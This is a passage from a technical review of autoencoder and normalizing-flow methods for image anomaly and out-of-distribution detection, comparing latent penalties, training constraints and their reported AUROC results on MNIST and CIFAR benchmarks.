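At the code sizes where reconstruction error works best, adding the distance raises the average AUROC only from 91.7 to 92.8, and the AUROC for the 5s falls by almost 12 points. With a code of 64 numbers, adding the distance raises the average from 83.0 to 95.9. The larger code lets the autoencoder reconstruct more of the wrong digits, but many of those digits have unusual codes. The combined score also depends much less on code size, and its average is above 92 at every size tested from 8 to 128.

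The benefit disappears when the latent space is very small or very large. With two latent numbers, adding the distance lowers the AUROC for five of the ten digits. With 798, slightly more than the number of pixels in a digit image, it lowers the AUROC for six, and the average falls from 79.9 to 78.3. The distance probably fails at 798 because the covariance matrix then has about 319,000 distinct entries, which must be estimated from only about 5,000 training images per digit.

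Denouden and colleagues left photographs and models with several normal classes to future work. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) later wrote in *Likelihood Regret* that the method improved on reconstruction error alone but was still ineffective in many of their experiments.

### The penalty inside a variational autoencoder

A VAE already has a term for unusual codes in its training objective. For each number in the code, its encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single value. The decoder then works from a code z drawn at random from this distribution, which is written q(z|x). Training should ideally maximize the probability p(x) of each training image, but that is too expensive to compute, so it maximizes a lower bound:

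log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is an average over codes drawn from q, and it is high when the decoder's output matches the image. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much q differs from a fixed distribution p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. If q is Gaussian too, with independent coordinates, the divergence is

½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

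A coordinate with σ = 1 adds nothing to the KL term if its mean is 0 and adds 4.5 if its mean is 3. The μ² part therefore resembles a squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the latent space. The KL term is a constraint during training, and it acts as a latent penalty only if the detection score also includes it.

An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, left out the latent-space penalty. Their score, the "reconstruction probability", estimates only the reconstruction term. For each image they draw several codes, and for each code the decoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel. An error of 0.2 in a pixel has little effect on the score if the standard deviation is 0.2, but if it is 0.02, the same error is ten standard deviations and the squared term is 100 times as large. An and Cho reported better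 detection than with ordinary autoencoders or PCA.

They also argued that a probability makes the threshold more objective, since a probability of 1% means the same thing for any data. This argument doesn't hold for continuous pixel values, where the decoder gives a probability density. The density changes if someone rescales the pixels from 0–1 to 0–255, and the threshold has to change with it. *Deep Generative Model using Unregularized Score for Anomaly Detection with Heterogeneous Complexity* (2018) also proposes an "unregularized" VAE score, for data that varies in complexity.

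Keeping the KL term does not guarantee a good score either. Xiao and colleagues estimated log p(x) from several codes per image and treated low values as a sign of an anomaly. A VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) had an AUROC of 16.5 against MNIST digits. One trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 16.1 against house numbers from SVHN. Both models therefore usually assigned higher probability to the unfamiliar images than to the familiar ones. The CIFAR-10 model assigned even higher probability to images of a single colour. They also noticed that the VAEs reconstructed the unfamiliar images surprisingly well.

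The two terms can conflict in such a score. Suppose a normal image has a reconstruction term of 100 and a KL term of 20, while a smooth, unfamiliar image has 60 and 45. The unfamiliar image's higher KL term correctly marks it as unusual, but its total is 105, compared with 120 for the normal image, so it looks more normal. The terms also conflict in training, because accurate reconstruction requires codes that differ from image to image, while the KL term pulls them all towards the same Gaussian.

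Xiao and colleagues obtained better results with a score called "likelihood regret". They keep the decoder fixed, search for the code distribution that gives the highest lower bound for the image, and measure the improvement over the distribution the encoder produced. The improvement should be small for familiar images because the encoder was trained on similar ones. Likelihood regret raised the AUROC from 16.5 to 99.9 for clothing against digits, and from 16.1 to 87.6 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. It requires a separate optimization for every image tested.

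### Codes that form several clusters

The Mahalanobis distance treats the training codes as one cloud around a mean. Suppose half of the codes lie near −3 and half near 3, each group with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean is 0, so a code of 0 gets the lowest possible distance even though no training codes are near it. The blends of the digits 0 and 1 that Bouman and Heskes found between the two classes could escape detection in this way.

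A Gaussian mixture model handles this case by adding up several Gaussians. *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, by Zong, Song and colleagues (2018), fits such a mixture to the code and the reconstruction error together. If v is the vector that joins the two, the score, called the energy, is

energy(v) = −log Σₖ φₖ N(v; μₖ, Σₖ)

where φₖ is the weight of the k-th Gaussian N, with mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ. With a single Gaussian, the energy is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. With two Gaussians that match the clusters at −3 and 3, the energy at 0 is about 17 higher than at either centre, so the gap between the clusters no longer looks normal. The error is now just one more coordinate, which means that an unusually low error can raise the energy as well.

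The method, DAGMM, trains the autoencoder and the mixture together, using a second network to help fit the mixture. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) explains that this lets the autoencoder adapt its codes to the density estimate. The paper also lists as a limitation that the user must choose the number of Gaussians and the design of both networks.

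DAGMM did poorly on photographs. *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations* (2018) tested a convolutional version on CIFAR-10, with one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The average AUROC was 53.1, and single classes ranged from 41.4 to 64.9. In the same test, a one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around the training data, reached 62.4 on an autoencoder's codes and 62.0 on raw pixels. The codes were hardly more useful than the pixels, even though the experimenters had tuned the support vector machine with knowledge of the anomalies.

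### Predicting the code one number at a time

Abati, Porrello and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Space Autoregression for Novelty Detection*, make no assumption about the shape of the code distribution. A second network predicts each number in the code from the ones before it, so that the probability of the whole code is a product:

p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂|z₁) · … · p(z_d|z₁, …, z_{d−1})

The encoder keeps every number between 0 and 1, and the network divides this range into 100 bins and assigns a probability to each. If the first number falls in a bin with probability 0.5 and the second in a bin with probability 0.1, a two-number code has a probability of 0.05. Its "surprise" is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. All three networks train together to minimize

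‖x − D(E(x))‖² − λ log p(z)

averaged over the training images. Training therefore also pushes the encoder towards predictable codes. With λ = 100, an autoencoder trained on 7s reconstructed them as nearly identical copies of a few typical 7s.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives a reason to expect a latent-space distance to help. When many training images look alike, an autoencoder may output a blurry image close to their average, which gives normal images a large reconstruction error. Their latent codes are still typical of the training data, so their small latent-space distance offsets some of that error.

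Abati and colleagues trained one model per class on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and averaged the AUROC over the ten classes. They also trained a denoising autoencoder and a VAE with the same encoder and decoder design.

| Model and score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder, error | 94.2 | 59.0 |
| VAE, lower bound with KL term | 96.9 | 58.6 |
| Autoregressive model, error | 94.9 | 60.3 |
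| Autoregressive model, surprise | 92.6 | 62.7 |
| Autoregressive model, both | 97.5 | 64.1 |

The table helps separate the effect of the training constraint from that of the latent penalty. Replacing denoising with the constraint raised the AUROC of the error by about one point on each dataset. Adding the surprise to the score raised it by another 2.6 points on MNIST and 3.8 on CIFAR-10. The resulting 64.1 on CIFAR-10 is still weak, only three points above kernel density estimation, a classical method that compares each image with the training set directly. On one of two video surveillance datasets, adding the surprise left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 72.5 compared with 72.6 for the error alone.

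Improving the inputs helped far more than improving the score. When Abati and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 pixels with features from a classifier trained on ImageNet, the AUROC rose to 72. It reached 99 with features from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 itself, but that classifier had learned from labelled examples of the classes that served as anomalies.

### Measuring the error in a classifier's features

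Jiang, Ge and colleagues, in *READ* (2023), use a classifier's features without giving it examples of the anomalies. Their autoencoder still rebuilds pixels, but they compare the original and the copy by passing both through the classifier and taking the features f from its second-to-last layer. The latent space in this method is therefore the classifier's. One version of the score adds two squared Mahalanobis distances:

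minᵢ (f(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μᵢ) + λ (f(x) − f(x̂))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − f(x̂))

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, μᵢ is the mean feature vector of class i, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. The first distance is from the image to the nearest class, which avoids using a single mean for several clusters. The second is the reconstruction error in feature space.

Jiang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the normal data and averaged the results over nine OOD datasets. They also tested a second version that retrains the classifier and uses Euclidean distances. In the table, λ is 1, and "missed" is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal images.

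| Score | AUROC, original classifier | Missed, original classifier | AUROC, retrained classifier | Missed, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest class | 90.2 | 46.3% | 97.2 | 13.7% |
| Reconstruction error in features | 75.4 | 55.3% | 59.1 | 78.7% |
| Sum | 90.8 | 37.6% | 97.5 | 12.4% |

Most of the detection here comes from the distance to the nearest class. Adding reconstruction error reduces the share of missed images by almost nine percentage points with the original classifier, but helps little once the classifier has been retrained.

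Jiang and colleagues found that the error was lower for simple images, such as house numbers, than for normal ones. To compensate, they measured how well each image compressed with a standard lossless method. If the result was within the usual range for training images, they set λ to 0.5. Otherwise, they left it at 1. With the original classifier, this adjustment raised the AUROC from 90.8 to 92.3. Also altering each image slightly before scoring it raised the AUROC to 93.4 and lowered the share of missed images to 28.5%.

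### Scaling and weighting the two terms

Reconstruction error and latent distance are in different units, so adding them directly would give an arbitrary result. Denouden and colleagues divide each term by its standard deviation on normal validation images. Abati and colleagues subtract each term's largest value on normal validation images and divide by its range, so the term's weight depends on its extreme values. If the surprise normally runs from 10 to 20 but one odd validation image has a value of 60, the range grows from 10 to 50 and the surprise's weight falls by four fifths.

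In a VAE, the assumed pixel noise sets the weight of the reconstruction error relative to the KL term. If the noise is Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation s, the reconstruction term is the squared error divided by 2s², plus a constant. A squared error of 8 contributes 4 when s is 1 and 400 when s is 0.1, while the KL formula stays the same. DAGMM learns the relative scale of code and error through its covariance matrices. READ measures both terms in the same feature space.

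None of these methods needs OOD images from the test sets to set the weight. Abati and colleagues also tuned their other settings on normal images alone. Jiang and colleagues fixed λ at 0.5 or 1, and chose the strength of the image alteration using artificial anomalies such as random noise and scrambled photographs. The choice of model can still depend on anomalies. In Denouden and colleagues' results, for instance, finding the best code size for each digit required testing on the other digits.

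Weights set using only normal images cannot reflect how well each term detects anomalies. Suppose the reconstruction error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both normal images and anomalies, and the anomalies average 2 higher. The AUROC is then 92. Adding an independent latent term that separates the two groups equally well raises it to 98. Adding an independent latent term with the same spread but no information about anomalies lowers it to 84. The drop from 92.0 to 80.2 for the 5s is even larger, which could mean that the other digits tended to have more ordinary codes than real 5s.

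### Anomalies with ordinary codes

An anomaly can also have a code close to the normal ones, in which case the latent penalty doesn't help detect it. This is hard to rule out, because an encoder learns to keep what distinguishes normal images from one another and may discard whatever makes an anomaly unusual. Abati and colleagues argue that their training pushes the codes of unfamiliar images into the region that normal codes occupy. They consider this an advantage for the reconstruction error, since the decoder then receives only ordinary codes.

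Their results show that the codes of unfamiliar and normal images overlap only in part. On MNIST, the surprise alone had an AUROC of 92.6; it would have been 50 if unfamiliar digits had the same codes as normal ones. On CIFAR-10 it was 62.7, so the codes of different kinds of photograph overlapped much more.

A large reconstruction error can still reveal an anomalous image whose latent code looks normal. In the digit experiment by Yamaç and colleagues, the reconstruction error caught most of the 8s even though their codes looked normal, but most of the 9s passed both tests.

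A latent penalty can also miss codes that are too close to the mean. If the codes follow a 64-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all of them lie about 8 standard deviations from the mean, since √64 is 8. A code exactly at the mean would therefore be very unusual, yet its Mahalanobis distance is zero. To compute their penalized reconstruction error, Osada and colleagues instead shift a code before decoding it if it is unusually short or long.

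Near-OOD photographs give the clearest evidence for the objection. Jiang and colleagues compared the full version of READ, using the original classifier, with two detectors that use no reconstruction error. One uses the classifier's confidence in its top label, and the other is Lee and colleagues' earlier Mahalanobis detector. The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

| OOD images | Classifier confidence | Mahalanobis detector | READ |
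|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 91.5 | 94.2 | 98.3 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 88.2 | 93.5 | 97.7 |
| Textures | 88.4 | 96.3 | 98.0 |
| SVHN | 91.9 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 88.1 | 80.3 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.8 | 79.7 | 79.2 |

READ did best on textures and on the resized collections, although the resizing may explain part of its advantage on the latter. On CIFAR-100 and Places365, both distance-based detectors did clearly worse than the classifier's confidence, and reconstruction error made almost no difference. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, READ missed 95.0% of the OOD images, the Mahalanobis detector missed 93.9%, and classifier confidence missed 81.8%.

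## Can training stop an autoencoder from reconstructing unfamiliar images?

Training can only partly stop an autoencoder from reconstructing unfamiliar images. Most methods limit what the decoder can produce, so that it reconstructs an unfamiliar image as something familiar, with a large error. In one-class tests, where one class is normal and all the others are anomalies, these limits have usually raised the AUROC by one to five points. Larger gains on photographs have come from comparing features instead of pixels, or from training on deliberately damaged images.

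### A memory of normal prototypes

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, put a memory between the encoder and the decoder. The memory holds N vectors m₁, …, m_N, which the network learns during training and keeps fixed afterwards. The decoder never receives the code z itself, only a weighted average of the stored vectors:

ẑ = Σᵢ wᵢ mᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(cos(z, mᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z, mⱼ))

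The cosine cos(z, mᵢ) is 1 when z and mᵢ point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the vectors most like z get the most weight. The detection score is still the plain squared error.

The average always lies within the region that the stored vectors span. In the diagonal example, if every stored code lies between 0 and 3, the code 100 is replaced by a number in that range. The autoencoder then reconstructs the point (100, 100) as (3, 3) at the furthest, with an error of at least 137 instead of zero. But the average of a stored vector for the digit 0 and one for the digit 1 might still decode to a blend of the two digits, so the memory doesn't rule out interpolation.

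Gong and colleagues make such blends harder by setting every weight below a threshold to zero, rescaling the rest, and adding a training term that favours a few large weights over many small ones. The threshold matters because the cosine varies so little that, with 100 stored vectors, no weight can exceed about 7% before thresholding. Without the threshold, every code would be a mixture of all 100 vectors.

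In one-class tests, the memory raised the AUROC from 96.2 to 97.5 on MNIST and from 57.1 to 60.9 on CIFAR-10. Most of the gain came from the memory itself, since the version without the threshold and the extra training term reached 97.3 and 60.6. A memory model trained on 5s turned a 9 into a 5 of similar shape, whereas the ordinary autoencoder reproduced the 9 fairly well.

### Filling the latent space with normal images

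Perera, Nallapati and Xiang (2019), in *OCGAN*, trained an autoencoder on images of the digit 8 and found that it also reconstructed 1s, 5s, 6s and 9s well. When they interpolated between the latent codes of two 8s, some of the codes in between decoded to something like a 1. They propose training the autoencoder so that every point in the latent space decodes to an 8.

This takes four changes to a denoising autoencoder. The encoder's last layer squashes each number in the code to between −1 and 1, so the latent space is a box with no remote regions. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the codes of training images from random points in the box, and the encoder trains against it until the codes fill the box evenly. Another discriminator does the same for images, comparing real ones with images decoded from random points. The fourth change is a search that starts from random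 points and takes a few gradient steps towards codes whose images a separate classifier rejects. The decoder then trains on those codes.

The AUROC on MNIST rose from 95.7 for the autoencoder alone to 95.9 with the discriminator for codes, 97.1 with both discriminators and 97.5 with the search added. The discriminator for images accounted for 1.2 of the 1.8 points gained. The published comparison makes the improvement look larger because it lists an earlier denoising autoencoder at 87.7, eight points below Perera and colleagues' own starting point. The full method reached 65.7 on CIFAR-10.

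According to *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction under Compact Latent Space for One-Class Novelty Detection* (2020), squashing the codes can push different normal images onto nearly the same code, which blurs their reconstructions and raises their error. The paper's model has no squashing layer and relies on the discriminator to keep the codes inside the box. Training also teaches the network to recover random codes after decoding them, so that no part of the box goes unused. The model measures reconstruction quality in several hidden layers of the image discriminator, not in pixels.

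The model reached 74.1 on CIFAR-10, but its ablation suggests that the training constraint was not the main reason. The table gives the AUROC for three versions of the model, each with three detection scores. The two feature scores compare the image and its reconstruction in the discriminator's second-to-last layer, one by Euclidean distance and the other mainly by the angle between the feature vectors.

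| Model | Pixel error | Feature distance | Feature angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squashed codes | 63.2 | 66.2 | 68.0 |
| Discriminators only, no squashing | 63.2 | 68.5 | 70.8 |
| Full model | 63.5 | 71.2 | 74.1 |

The three versions perform almost identically when scored by pixel error. The better training helps only when the score uses features, which suggests that its improvements barely affect pixel differences.

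### Stop signs and attacked digits

Two of these compact-latent methods were also tested against oblivious adversarial attacks, using photographs of stop signs from a German traffic-sign dataset. *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction* used the Boundary Attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and shrinks the change while keeping the classifier's label wrong. The AUROC was 92.9 with the angle score and 87.7 with feature distance.

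Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Regularized Generative Dual Adversarial Network For Abnormal Detection*, pass each image through two autoencoders in a row and score the total pixel difference at the end. The second autoencoder learns to reconstruct real images well and the first one's outputs badly, which makes it act as a discriminator. A further training term keeps the code informative about its own image, so that the network can tell the right image for a code from a random one. The method had an AUROC of 98.5 on one-class MNIST. On stop signs, Chen and colleagues compared it with an ordinary convolutional autoencoder and with a one-class detector that doesn't use reconstruction:

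| Attack | Ordinary autoencoder | One-class detector | Two autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 79.1 | 80.3 | 90.5 |
| FGSM | 36.7 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| BIM | 45.1 | 81.8 | 85.9 |
| DeepFool | 36.8 | 65.8 | 84.6 |

For three of the four attacks, the ordinary autoencoder had lower errors on attacked signs than on clean ones. Chen and colleagues don't explain this. They also don't report how much the attacks changed the images, so it is hard to tell how demanding the test was. Their ablation also looks odd, because a single autoencoder scored only 51.0 on MNIST, where Gong and colleagues got 96.2 and Perera and colleagues 95.7 from theirs. Much of the second autoencoder's apparent benefit may come from comparing it with a weak baseline.

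For digit images altered by an attack, Alipour and SeyyedSalehi (2024), in *Robust Image Classification in the Presence of Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Samples*, use a different constraint. Their autoencoder feeds its output back in as input several times, and they train it to make each digit an attractor, a point to which nearby inputs return. They do this by penalizing the squared entries of the Jacobian matrix, which describes how the output changes when the input changes slightly. If a change of 0.2 in the input changes the output by only 0.1, the next pass reduces the change to about 0.05, and it fades with further passes.

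The network distinguished MNIST digits from Fashion-MNIST clothing with 98.8% accuracy, and from greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs with 99.3% accuracy. Under strong FGSM attacks, accuracy fell only to 98.5% and 98.9%. Both are far-OOD pairs. The aim also differs from that of the stop-sign tests, because Alipour and SeyyedSalehi want to classify an attacked digit correctly rather than flag it. Their network still labelled 87.1% of heavily attacked digits correctly.

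### Raising the error of images the model finds easy

Bouman and Heskes found blind spots by searching the latent space for images that came back with almost no error. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, build a search of this kind into training. Their normalized autoencoder treats reconstruction error as the basis of a probability: the lower the error R(x), the more probable the image. In its simplest form,

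p(x) = exp(−R(x)) / Ω

where Ω is the sum of exp(−R) over all possible images, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose only three images exist: a normal one with an error of 1, and two unfamiliar ones with errors of 0 and 4. The normal image then has a probability of 0.27, and the unfamiliar image with zero error has 0.72. An ordinary autoencoder can only improve matters by lowering the normal image's error. A normalized one can also raise the error of the unfamiliar image. If that error goes from 0 to 5, the normal image's probability rises to 0.94.

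Summing Ω over all possible images is infeasible, so training draws samples that the model currently considers probable, meaning images it reconstructs well, and raises their error. Where the samples resemble the training data, this increase is cancelled by the training that lowers error on real examples. Elsewhere the error goes up. Yoon and colleagues report that this method detects outliers significantly better than ordinary autoencoders. If the sampling misses a kind of unfamiliar image that the model reconstructs well, training doesn't correct the problem.

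*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Adversarial Mirrored AutoEncoders* (2020) changes what the discriminator sees. A discriminator that sees one image at a time can check only whether a reconstruction looks like a normal image, so a neat 4 would pass even if the input was a 7. The mirrored version judges pairs. It compares (x, x), the image next to itself, with (x, x̂), the image next to its reconstruction, and training minimizes

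max over D of the average of D(x, x) − D(x, x̂)

where D is a discriminator whose output can't change faster than its input. The pair (7, 4) is easy to tell from (7, 7), so the autoencoder has to return the right digit and not just a plausible one. The aim, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, is to avoid the blur that comes with pixel-based losses. The method also decodes mixtures of training codes and trains the results to look real, which targets the gaps between clusters, and it penalizes long codes.

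### Compressing the code as far as possible

Zhou's condition for a large reconstruction error is that an unfamiliar image gets a code that normal images also have. Checking this normally requires estimating how the normal codes are distributed, which is difficult in many dimensions. Zhou instead proposes shrinking the region where codes may lie. Suppose codes may lie anywhere from 0 to 10 but the training images use only 0 to 3. A code of 7 is then permitted, although no normal image has it. If training confines the codes to a range of length 3, the training images need the whole range to remain distinguishable, so any code inside it is one that normal images have.

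Too much compression destroys the detail needed to reconstruct normal images. Zhou reduces this problem in two ways. The autoencoder reconstructs a classifier's features, so it doesn't have to store pixel detail unrelated to the class. It also reconstructs them in stages. The encoder turns the feature vector v into one number per class, Wv, then turns Wv into class probabilities. One decoder rebuilds v from Wv, and another rebuilds Wv from the probabilities, so each only has to restore what one step removed. Training uses the ordinary classification loss, which pushes the probabilities of a normal image towards 1 for its own class and 0 for the rest.

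For each stage, Zhou measures the error relative to the length of the original vector:

‖f − f̃‖ / ‖f‖

Here f is the vector, f̃ is its reconstruction, and both are divided by ‖f‖, the length of f. A normal vector of length 10 with an error of 2 therefore scores 0.2, while an unfamiliar vector of length 4 with an error of 1.2 scores 0.3. Without the division, the normal vector would have the higher score. Because f̃ is divided by ‖f‖ rather than by its own length, a reconstruction that points in the right direction but is half as long as f still has an error of 0.5.

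The final score multiplies three probabilities that measure how an image compares with held-out normal images. Two are based on the two stages' errors, and the third on the largest class probability. The third is a latent penalty that in effect measures the classifier's confidence, so the results don't isolate what the training constraint contributes.

Zhou started with the autoregressive model of Abati and colleagues and changed one part at a time, using CIFAR-100 as the normal data. "Accepted" is the share of TinyImageNet images that pass as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-100 images. Zhou calls this the false-positive rate.

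| Version | Cropped: AUROC | Cropped: accepted | Resized: AUROC | Resized: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, plain error | 89.2 | 42.0% | 89.4 | 51.2% |
| Features, plain error | 36.7 | 99.5% | 80.1 | 78.8% |
| Features, normalized error | 98.6 | 5.9% | 95.2 | 20.3% |
| Classification loss as constraint | 99.1 | 3.0% | 96.4 | 17.7% |
| Reconstruction in stages | 91.3 | 0.2% | 90.8 | 2.5% |
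| Final version | 99.4 | 1.5% | 98.4 | 6.6% |

The largest improvement comes from normalizing the error, and the new constraint adds 0.5 and 1.2 points of AUROC. The 0.2% in Zhou's abstract comes from the next-to-last version, which the final one replaces with a smoother score. It is also inconsistent with the 91.3% AUROC reported beside it, because a detector that accepts 95% of normal images and only 0.2% of the others must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.998, or 94.8%. The final version's 1.5% is safer to quote.

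Even that number depends on the classifier. With a DenseNet in place of the Wide-ResNet, the final version accepted 14.8% of the cropped images. Zhou attributes this to the method's need for very confident classifiers, which is also why Zhou trained both without weight decay, a standard term that keeps a network's weights small. Leaving it out lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77% to 72% for the DenseNet, but only from 78% to 77% for the Wide-ResNet.

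### What cropping and resizing might contribute

CIFAR images usually show a whole object, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. A 32 by 32 crop of a 64 by 64 TinyImageNet picture covers a quarter of it and may show a patch of fur or part of a wheel. A detector could reject such crops because of their framing and scale, whatever they depict. Resized images keep the framing but may still differ from CIFAR images in smoothness.

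Zhou's results are compatible with a framing effect, since the final version accepted a smaller share of cropped images than of resized ones (1.5% against 6.6% for TinyImageNet, and 3.7% against 5.5% for LSUN scenes). But a fragment of an object is also harder to assign to a class, which would lower the classifier's confidence even without any artifact. Zhou did not run a control that could separate the two explanations, such as enlarging CIFAR-100 test images, cropping them in the same way and counting how many the detector rejects. Zhou also did not test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where artifacts could not help because both datasets have the same format.

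### Pushing reconstructions away from damaged copies

Yamaç and colleagues also train the autoencoder on images it ought to reconstruct badly, which they make by damaging normal ones. Let x be a normal image, x̃ a damaged copy, x̂ the network's reconstruction of the damaged copy, and δ the distance between x and x̃. The push-pull loss is

‖x̂ − x‖ + max(0, αδ − ‖x̂ − x̃‖)

The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean image. The second pushes it away from the damaged image and becomes zero once the distance between the reconstruction and the damaged image reaches α times δ, so more severe damage requires a larger distance. The full training objective adds the ordinary reconstruction error on clean images and sometimes a term that favours codes with few active numbers. Without the ordinary reconstruction error, nothing would keep the reconstructions of clean images close to the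 originals.

Suppose α = 1 and the training point (3, 3), at the end of the diagonal, has a damaged copy at (5, 5), a distance δ of 2.83 away. A network that copies its input has a loss of 2.83 from the pull term and 2.83 from the push term, while one that returns (3, 3) has a loss of zero. The loss thus penalizes extrapolation that plain autoencoder training does not. But it constrains the error only around the damaged copies, so if none of them reach (100, 100), the error there is unconstrained.

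With α = 0 the push disappears and the method becomes a denoising autoencoder. On one-class CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 69.0 for the plain autoencoder, 69.3 with α = 0, 69.5 with α = 1 and 71.3 with α = 2, after which it levelled off. Most of the gain therefore appears at a setting where perfect repair no longer satisfies the loss. In the example with α = 2, returning (3, 3) and overshooting to (2, 2) both give a loss of 2.83. Yamaç and colleagues argue that a margin above 1 makes sense because real images lie near the ideal surfaces, not exactly on them. However, α = 2 satisfies their own bound only if an image's distance from those surfaces, plus any remaining push error, is at least as large as the damage.

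The nested version freezes the trained autoencoder and trains a second one on its codes with the same loss. It is meant to address join blindness, where the first autoencoder's range is too broad. When 1, 3 and 7 were the anomalous digits, the AUROC was 70.4 for the plain autoencoder, 71.0 with nesting alone, 72.2 with the push-pull loss alone, and 81.6 with both.

On one-class CIFAR-10, the nested version reached 71.7, compared with 69.6 for the best earlier method in the paper's table, which penalizes long codes in both training and scoring. That table omits the 74.1 from *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction*. Yamaç and colleagues chose which version of the model to keep by testing it every 20 steps on a validation set that contained anomalies. They followed the earlier method's protocol, so the comparison with 69.6 is reasonably fair, but an operator with only normal images couldn't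 select a model this way. Perera and colleagues, by contrast, kept the model with the lowest reconstruction error on validation images.

### Photographs with unseen damage

Push-pull training showed its clearest gain on photographs with damage such as blur and rain. Yamaç and colleagues created the damaged copies for training with artificial blur, sensor noise, shrinking and JPEG compression. The table gives the average AUROC for each kind of damage in the test.

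| Damage | Settings | Plain autoencoder | Push-pull | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Blur | 7 | 56.8 | 88.9 | 90.3 |
| Rain | 5 | 44.0 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Underwater | 3 | 29.5 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
| All | 16 | 50.4 | 92.9 | 94.1 |

Rain and underwater scenes are new kinds of damage, while the blur differs from the training blur mainly because it comes from real motion in video. The method needs noticeable damage to work well, and at the mildest of five blur levels the plain autoencoder did better, scoring 72.7 against 60.8 for push-pull and 60.0 for the nested version.

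The rain and underwater results have a further weakness. Their clean images came from a different collection, cropped from very high-resolution photographs, so a detector could separate the two by source. Yamaç and colleagues tested blurred frames from the GoPro video set against both kinds of clean image, and the scores changed. The plain autoencoder's score fell from 41.1 against the frames' own sharp versions to 16.2 against the high-resolution crops, while push-pull's rose from 94.7 to 99.8.

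Push-pull reconstructed the sharp GoPro frames at 33.8 dB on average, compared with 44.3 dB for the high-resolution crops, which is roughly eleven times the squared error. It reconstructed rainy images from three of the five rain sets more accurately than the sharp GoPro frames. An error threshold set on the crops and low enough to catch most of the rain would therefore also flag many sharp video frames.

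### Why one-class CIFAR-10 stays hard

A plain autoencoder scored 57.1 on CIFAR-10 in tests by Gong and colleagues and 69.0 in tests by Yamaç and colleagues. The 12-point difference is several times the gain that either group got from its constraint. The groups used different networks, image preprocessing and ways of choosing the final model, and no one has worked out how much each contributed to the difference. Scores from separate papers are therefore a poor guide to which constraint works best.

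All of them are low compared with MNIST, where push-pull training reached 99.4. Perera and colleagues note that MNIST digits are centred on an empty background, while CIFAR-10 objects appear in many positions and settings. *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction* adds that the images within a class are very diverse and too few to cover the variation. If dogs are the normal class, a model that can reconstruct them in every pose and setting has learned most of what it needs to reconstruct a cat in one of those settings, but a model with a narrower range fails on unusual dogs.

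Background probably explains part of the variation between classes. The nested version scored 83.3 with ships as the normal class and 60.0 with birds. Ships mostly appear against water and sky, which sets them apart from most other classes, whereas birds appear against almost any background.

Pixel distance is the other obstacle, as it was for the 9s among the digits. Two photographs of the same dog on light and dark grass can differ more in their pixels than photographs of a dog and a cat on the same grass. Yamaç and colleagues call this a limitation of their method and see it most clearly on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, where the nested version averaged 68.9, while a detector that learns to recognize how an image has been rotated or shifted reached 78.7. *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction* proves that this second detector fails completely when the normal images look equally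 natural at every rotation and position, as some textures do.

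## How does the penalized reconstruction error work?

The penalized reconstruction error (PRE), which Osada and colleagues presented at a computer vision conference in 2023, combines a flow's reconstruction error with a latent penalty. Instead of adding the two numbers, it shifts a code of unusual length before decoding it, which increases the reconstruction error. An unshifted code still has some reconstruction error because computers round numbers, but there is a stronger case for using the shift than for relying on rounding.

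### Normalizing flows and their likelihood

A normalizing flow is a network f with an exact inverse f⁻¹ that turns an image x into a code z = f(x) of the same size. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so x and z both consist of 3,072 numbers, and there is no bottleneck. In theory, f⁻¹(f(x)) equals x for every image, whether or not it resembles the training data.

Flows owe their invertibility to simple layers. Glow, the flow behind PRE, uses affine coupling layers, which split their input into two halves a and b, leave a unchanged and replace b with

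b · s(a) + t(a)

where s and t are ordinary neural networks. To undo the layer, the computer recalculates s(a) and t(a) from the unchanged half, subtracts t(a) and divides by s(a). Glow also mixes the numbers between coupling layers, so that later layers change what earlier ones left alone.

Training pushes the codes of the training images towards a standard Gaussian distribution, in which every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the others. Because f is invertible, the model also gives each image an exact probability density, or likelihood. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) splits its logarithm into two terms:

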